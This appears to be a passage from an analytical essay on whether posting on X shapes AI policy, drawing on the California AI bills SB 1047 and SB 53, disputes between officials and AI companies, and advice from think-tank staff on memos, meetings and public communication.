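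The new bill was also closer to Ball's views. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to take precautions, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose their precautions. On a Lawfare podcast, Ball had already praised SB 1047's idea of transparency about safety plans. In *What's up with the States?*, an August 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he worried that later legislatures would turn SB 53's disclosure rules into heavier regulation, but he thought its drafters had shown restraint that was "worthy of applause". A year of hostile posts had not made agreement impossible, at least for someone willing to argue with his own side. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, had seen him on X challenging people who dismissed every worry about AI. Still, none of this shows that arguments on X changed Ball's mind.

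A rival explanation is that money and ideology divide the camps, and X only makes the division visible. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed SB 1047, told Pluribus News that a big part of the opposition was "dollar sign related", because venture capitalists gamble on large profits and accept the risks. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks similarly said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Both men supported the bill, and their explanation doesn't fit everyone. Ball says he got into the field to defend open-source AI because he feared that a few companies would otherwise hold too much power. For Wiblin, the best predictor of a person's views on AI governance is often how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI, and people can disagree about that without using X.

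A comparison of the two bills supports this explanation. X was available in both years, but Ball noted that SB 53 had attracted few threads and no comparable social media campaign. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's liability rules, and during its passage legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Companies had less to lose and opposed it less publicly. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they were "still quietly pushing back", so posts on X alone would have understated the opposition. The comparison is imperfect because an expert group appointed by the governor had also worked on the subject between the two bills.

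X can still make an existing division worse. In 2024 Garry Tan of Y Combinator saw a list of SB 1047 supporters with links to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI catastrophes. He responded on X, "EA just doing EA things." The post was funny to people who already agreed with him, but it dismissed the supporters for their associations and did not address the bill's merits.

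Ball blames particular words more than the platform. He thinks SB 1047's shutdown requirement provoked opponents because it made them think of science fiction about rogue AI, and that legislators can often avoid such words while keeping most of the policy. Wiblin was frustrated that the infighting had distracted people from measures that almost everyone should want, such as research into how AI models work internally. If he is right, the division did harm even where the two camps didn't disagree about policy.

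### What has the hostility cost?

Officials post too, and their attacks carry more weight. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests, in this case allegedly by frightening the public into supporting rules that would burden smaller competitors. The previous month, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules (*Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic, 2025).

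The accusation doesn't fit SB 53 well. Wiener explained on *Scaling Laws* that the bill requires developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose only a summary of their safety policies. Anthropic was therefore supporting rules that would apply more heavily to itself than to a startup. Ball, who isn't fond of regulation, also thought the bill posed little risk to small companies. Anthropic may still have expected to benefit in some other way, and outsiders can't tell a company's motives from a bill. A charge of bad faith is therefore hard to answer, and it moves the argument away from what the bill would do.

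Sacks' view did not remain government policy for long. Platformer reported that by May 2026 the administration was considering a formal review of new AI models before release, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to theirs. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) By then Sacks had left his post for a place on an advisory council. The change followed Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting weaknesses in software that officials considered it a national security risk. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) also links the change to this new class of model. The technology's capabilities seem to have mattered far more than anything either side had posted about it.

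Anthropic's relations with the administration stayed poor. The government tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic's most powerful models went offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that sources blamed personality clashes and Anthropic's inability to communicate effectively, while officials complained that the company had not honoured an executive order on cybersecurity. So a bad reputation with officials can hurt a company. But these disputes were about a contract and an order, and Sacks' post looks more like an early symptom of the hostility than a cause of it.

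*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by the autumn, lawmakers of both parties and White House advisers saw the AI industry's leaders as a political liability and wished they would talk less and build their products safely. Lawmakers complained that executives switched between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, another Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans.

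This is good evidence that public messaging can damage a speaker's standing, but it isn't specific to X. The examples include blog posts, public appearances and Friday evening announcements. One of the sharper exchanges was on LinkedIn, where Alex Bores, a New York legislator who works on AI bills, criticised a post by OpenAI's head of global affairs and called the company's proposals vague. Some of the anger was also about conduct, which leaving X would not have fixed. Officials said Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents that affected government websites, although Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. The report also doesn't show that officials feel the same way about researchers and think tanks, who have no product to sell, though at least one senior Democrat thought Coxon's warning was too extreme to be credible.

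Public accusations on X can also bring out facts. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote in a thread that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know why and who was funding the group. Readers could then compare that explanation with the reported request for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company over the matter.

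It is harder to show that the thread changed what OpenAI did. The thread came too late to affect SB 53, which became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Nobody has shown that OpenAI gave up its request because of the thread, or that it now treats its critics differently.

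## What do people who work in policy advise about posting?

People who work in policy give conflicting advice about posting, mostly because they disagree about how outsiders influence government. Some think officials respond to what the public is talking about, so experts need an audience. Others think a small number of officials and staffers make most decisions, so experts should help those people privately. Both sides rely mainly on their own experience and hand-picked successes.

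### The case for building an audience

In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *How to Engage with New Media*, a guide that urges nonprofits to communicate with the public. In it, DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell (2026) argue that op-eds and television interviews still matter but no longer reach enough people. Only 16% of Americans reported paying for news in 2025. The guide covers social media, podcasts and newsletters, so X is a small part of it.

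DiResta and colleagues advise organisations to answer four questions before posting: whom they want to reach, what they hope to achieve, who already shapes debate on the issue, and who should make the content. An organisation's own account mostly reaches people who already agree with it. To reach others, it usually has to brief someone they already follow or make content with that person. It also matters who already shapes the debate, because a newcomer can build support on an issue that the political parties haven't claimed, but will probably face attacks alone in a debate that hostile influencers dominate.

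What to measure depends on the goal. A group that wants a larger audience should count new followers, email sign-ups and returning readers. If it wants to make an issue more prominent, it should look at how many people outside its own channels discuss the issue, and whether they use the group's phrases. A group that wants people to act should count calls, donations and event sign-ups, and check how quickly it can correct a false claim. These are sensible measures of reach and attention, but they don't measure changes to bills or votes.

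DiResta and colleagues give two reasons for think tanks to build a public audience, even if they can already phone the senators who matter to them. First, they say online figures sometimes move officials directly, and they credit the podcaster Joe Rogan with much of the Trump administration's sudden support for research on psychedelic medicine, which advocates had pursued slowly for two decades. Second, when an obscure issue goes viral or critics start a smear campaign, a group needs allies who will answer in public, and it can't find them in a few days. *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies* (DiResta and Kleinfeld, 2025) had already given the example of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, where a few weeks of misleading posts helped to justify dismantling the agency before its defenders could organise.

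For a small AI think tank, protection is the more convincing reason to post. Few analysts will have Rogan's audience, but anyone who works on a contested bill can become a target, as the supporters of SB 1047 did. Neither reason justifies chasing viral posts. DiResta and colleagues warn that a viral post brings "only a moment of visibility and attention, not lasting influence".

In one of their cases, an expert reached many more people through a partner. Sarah Labowitz, who studies climate disasters at Carnegie, published an article in March 2026 that got fewer than 1,000 views on Carnegie's website and just under 2,500 on its social media. The next month Edgar ONeal, a storm chaser with hundreds of thousands of followers, posted one of Labowitz's charts on Instagram and Facebook. Nearly 200,000 people saw it, and more than 1,000 engaged with it closely.

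This compares an article with a chart, on different platforms, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to ONeal. More importantly, the view count doesn't measure policy influence, since it doesn't show whether any of the 200,000 viewers worked on disaster policy or contacted an official. Labowitz's other experiment got a smaller but more promising response. She spent about $5,000 on a trip to St. Louis, where a tornado had struck in May 2025, and hosted a dinner for creators, journalists and local people. Afterward she got nearly a dozen calls from policymakers, creators and community leaders who wanted to work with her.

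The guide's clearest case of policy change is the campaign by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to keep smartphones away from children. Within two years of his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, 19 states had adopted phone-free school policies. Haidt posted on X, but he also hired a public relations firm, wrote a newsletter and spoke to hundreds of school principals at a time. Many teachers already wanted the phones gone. His success supports building public demand before opponents organise, but it provides little evidence about whether posting on X influences policy.

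### The case for direct work

Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank, judges a report by who uses it and for what purpose. In *How to shape policy from outside government*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service interview, he said that most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos, each written for a particular person and never published. When he was in government, he saw many very short summaries but never a table of statistical results. His group also publishes a good deal, mainly to build its network.

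In *What is Think Tank impact?*, Moss describes six steps from a group's resources to its ultimate goal. A group plans from the top of this table down and tracks its progress from the bottom up. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Step | Meaning | Example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate goal | The world the group wants | AI systems harm fewer people |
| Near-term result | A specific problem gets solved | Developers find dangerous flaws before release |
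| Impact | A rule changes or a new programme starts | A law requires outside testing |
| Influence | The right people trust and use the work | A committee staffer asks for a briefing |
| Outputs | Activities that share and sell the idea | A memo, a meeting or a thread on X |
| Inputs | People and money | A researcher's salary |

On this model, a thread with two million views is only an output. It starts to matter when it prompts someone who works on the bill to ask for more. Moss is just as sceptical of counting meetings, since a hundred may be worth less than one phone call with the right person. On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream*, a reflection on a 2026 conference, likewise treats a publication's launch as the start of the real work.

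Moss's main example is the World Bank's ban on funding nuclear power. Several organisations worked for years to remove it and succeeded without a single report or public event. He thinks publicity can do harm, because policymakers need to feel that a change is their own, and a group that reveals too much may lose a contact for good. When he and a colleague proposed a new development finance agency to Senator Bob Corker, Corker called it a terrible idea in the first meeting, but by the third conversation his staffer was suggesting improvements. If the discussion had taken place on X, Corker would have had to change his position publicly.

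Private campaigns leave little evidence, though, so outsiders mostly have to take Moss's word for who caused a change. He does admit that the failure rate is very high.

Even a sympathetic staffer needs a proposal that can pass. In *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the institute's Alec Stapp advises people to write proposals that fit inside bills Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A vetocracy is a system in which many people can block a change. He gives this advice because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and since 1981 one party has held that many seats along with the House and the presidency for only about seven months. Senator Joe Manchin repeatedly failed to pass a full package to speed up permits for energy projects, but Congress included some smaller changes in the debt-ceiling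 deal of June 2023. A thread can make a proposal better known, but someone still has to write a version that fits inside a bill Congress has to pass.

Congressional staffers asked for this kind of help with AI in 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held that May and June while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash got many of them just by sending a short mass email. Lots of staffers asked for draft legislation, which Akash didn't have. Akash also wished that the policy paper had been much shorter than its 20-odd pages, and that a one-page summary had been ready from the start. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance. Akash thought finding allies like these was probably most of the trip's value.

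Akash pointed out that staffers are polite to visitors, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of influence. Akash's experience also supports public communication. Before the trip, Akash helped draft the Center's one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and cited it in meetings after its release. Akash later judged the work on the statement more than a hundred times as impactful as many other projects.

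UK legislators are accessible too. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025.

The best evidence for any direct method concerns messages from constituents. In two experiments, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would receive such messages. Those who did were 12% more likely to vote as the messages asked in the Michigan experiment, and 20% more likely in the New Hampshire one. Members of Congress represent far more people, so the effect on them may be smaller. Volunteers who spoke to ten current and former congressional staffers concluded that personal messages work much better than form letters. They were less sure about social media, partly because offices often don't log it with letters and calls. A post that persuades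 people in Ohio to write to their senator may therefore do more than a post that tags the senator.

Friendly meetings with staffers can still fail to produce action. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay from early 2025, argues that staffers are easy to meet but wait for a crisis before acting on an unusual idea. Advocates should therefore have proposals ready and publish their predictions in advance, and a dated post is an easy way to publish a prediction. The burst of attention after Coxon's warning was the kind of opportunity the essay describes. One reader objected that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without a crisis, so waiting may not always be necessary.

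### Which account fits AI?

The two sides disagree partly about whether the public or the elite leads opinion. According to the Aspen Institute, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, holds that elite opinion creates public opinion, so groups should concentrate on elites. DiResta and colleagues think online creators now shape what both the public and elites believe.

But even DiResta and Kleinfeld accept that targeted reports and private meetings still work for technical issues that the public hasn't noticed. AI mostly fit that description when Akash visited Congress in 2023, but not after Coxon's warning. The public can still overlook a single clause in a well-known bill, though, and private work is probably still the better way to change its wording.

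### Who in AI policy reads X?

Most of this advice is about public communication in general. The most direct testimony about X comes from an online discussion, in which someone who had worked on AI policy in Washington for about a year and a half wrote that many people in the field, with ordinary think tank or government jobs, spent time on X and read a lot of opinions about AI there. The writer was describing an informal sample of 10 to 20 people they knew fairly well and about 100 others they had met once or twice. Still, it suggests that a thread can reach people who advise on policy even if no politician sees it.

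The same person doubted that much of Washington's AI policy work was visible on X. Brundage (2024), who worked on policy research at OpenAI, similarly warned in an essay of career advice that people can easily post about a finished paper, but not about a long project or one they can't yet discuss. He also thought social media made the field look more polarised than it was, for instance between people who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety. Someone who learns about AI policy mainly from X may therefore overestimate how hostile the field is and how important that week's publications are.

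### Posting as a career route

Posting can help the person who posts, whether or not it affects policy. Brundage recommends using social media to get "discovered" and to get feedback on ideas. He considers written work valuable for a career in AI policy, and advises people to write everything from posts to formal papers, because short pieces bring feedback sooner. He also tells writers to be clear about their purpose, since a piece that makes its author better known may not help a policymaker.

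Dean Ball's career shows how public writing can lead to a government job. In February 2024 he was criticising SB 1047 in his newsletter, and in April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. There he could affect policy much more directly than he could as a writer, and he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which came out that July. He left in August.

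X probably played a modest part in Ball getting a job in the White House. He was active there, and his posts presumably brought readers to his newsletter. But the newsletter let him analyze bills clause by clause, he had worked in public policy before, and his doubts about regulation suited the new administration. Nobody has separated the effect of his posts from these advantages. His career is better evidence for writing detailed analysis in public than for posting often, though many people do both and don't get such a job.

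### What posting costs

Posting well takes time. DiResta and colleagues recommend frequent posts over a few polished ones, and think an organisation that takes posting seriously needs dedicated staff. DiResta and Kleinfeld suggest small in-house teams that turn an expert's reports into short videos and explainers. A large think tank can afford such a team, but a researcher working alone has to take the time from research or meetings.

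Opponents can also use old posts and articles against the person who wrote them. When the columnist David French and other Christian commentators launched a course on politics without partisanship, hostile influencers used his past writing to call him a heretic. French came to think that unknown people might do better in such a debate. Employers can read old posts too. Brundage gives applicants' written work a lot of weight, so a thoughtful public record should help. There is little evidence on how often a rash post has kept someone from getting or keeping a job in AI policy.

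Being labelled partisan is probably the most serious risk for anyone who wants to change federal law. Attacking a party may get an analyst more reposts, but that party's staff may stop answering, and most bills need votes from both parties. Haidt avoided this by criticising social media companies rather than either party. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* describes another damaging label, "not serious". Staffers stay friendly to people they label this way, but stop considering their proposals.

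### A worked example

Suppose a Senate committee is considering a bill that would make AI developers test each model for dangerous abilities once, before release. A researcher finds that models can do much more after developers connect them to new tools, so a single early test would miss some dangers.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* advises people to find out which document a decision requires. In this case, the document is an amendment to the testing clause, and it is due by the markup, the meeting where the committee amends the bill. The researcher should also ask colleagues to check the finding, because staff may not trust her again if they later find a mistake.

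She then writes a two-page memo for the staffer who handles the bill. The first page gives the finding, how confident she is in it and which clause it affects. The second page has replacement wording, such as a requirement to retest after adding a major new tool, and a reply to the most likely objection. The staffer can consult the memo when she isn't there, forward it and copy its wording.

Next she sends the memo to the sponsor's office and the committee's staff, and asks for a 20-minute meeting to learn what it got wrong. A staffer may tell her that small companies couldn't afford repeated tests, or that another senator's office is rewriting the clause. She can revise the memo to limit the duty to the largest developers, send it back that week, and ask for an introduction to the other office. As Moss found with Corker, a flat no in the first meeting isn't always final.

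She should usually post the thread last. In it, she explains the finding in plain language, links to the full study and leaves out anything staffers told her privately. The thread can reach journalists, other experts and offices she hadn't thought of contacting. People in the committee members' states can also learn from it what to ask for. If a staffer writes to her because of the thread, she already has a memo to send.

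She should post sooner if the markup is tomorrow and nobody has answered her emails, or if she has no contacts and needs the thread to find some. She might also post after an office has listened to her case and refused, but that could end her private conversation with the office. In each case, she should judge the thread by whether anyone working on the bill asks for the memo, and judge the memo by whether the clause changes.
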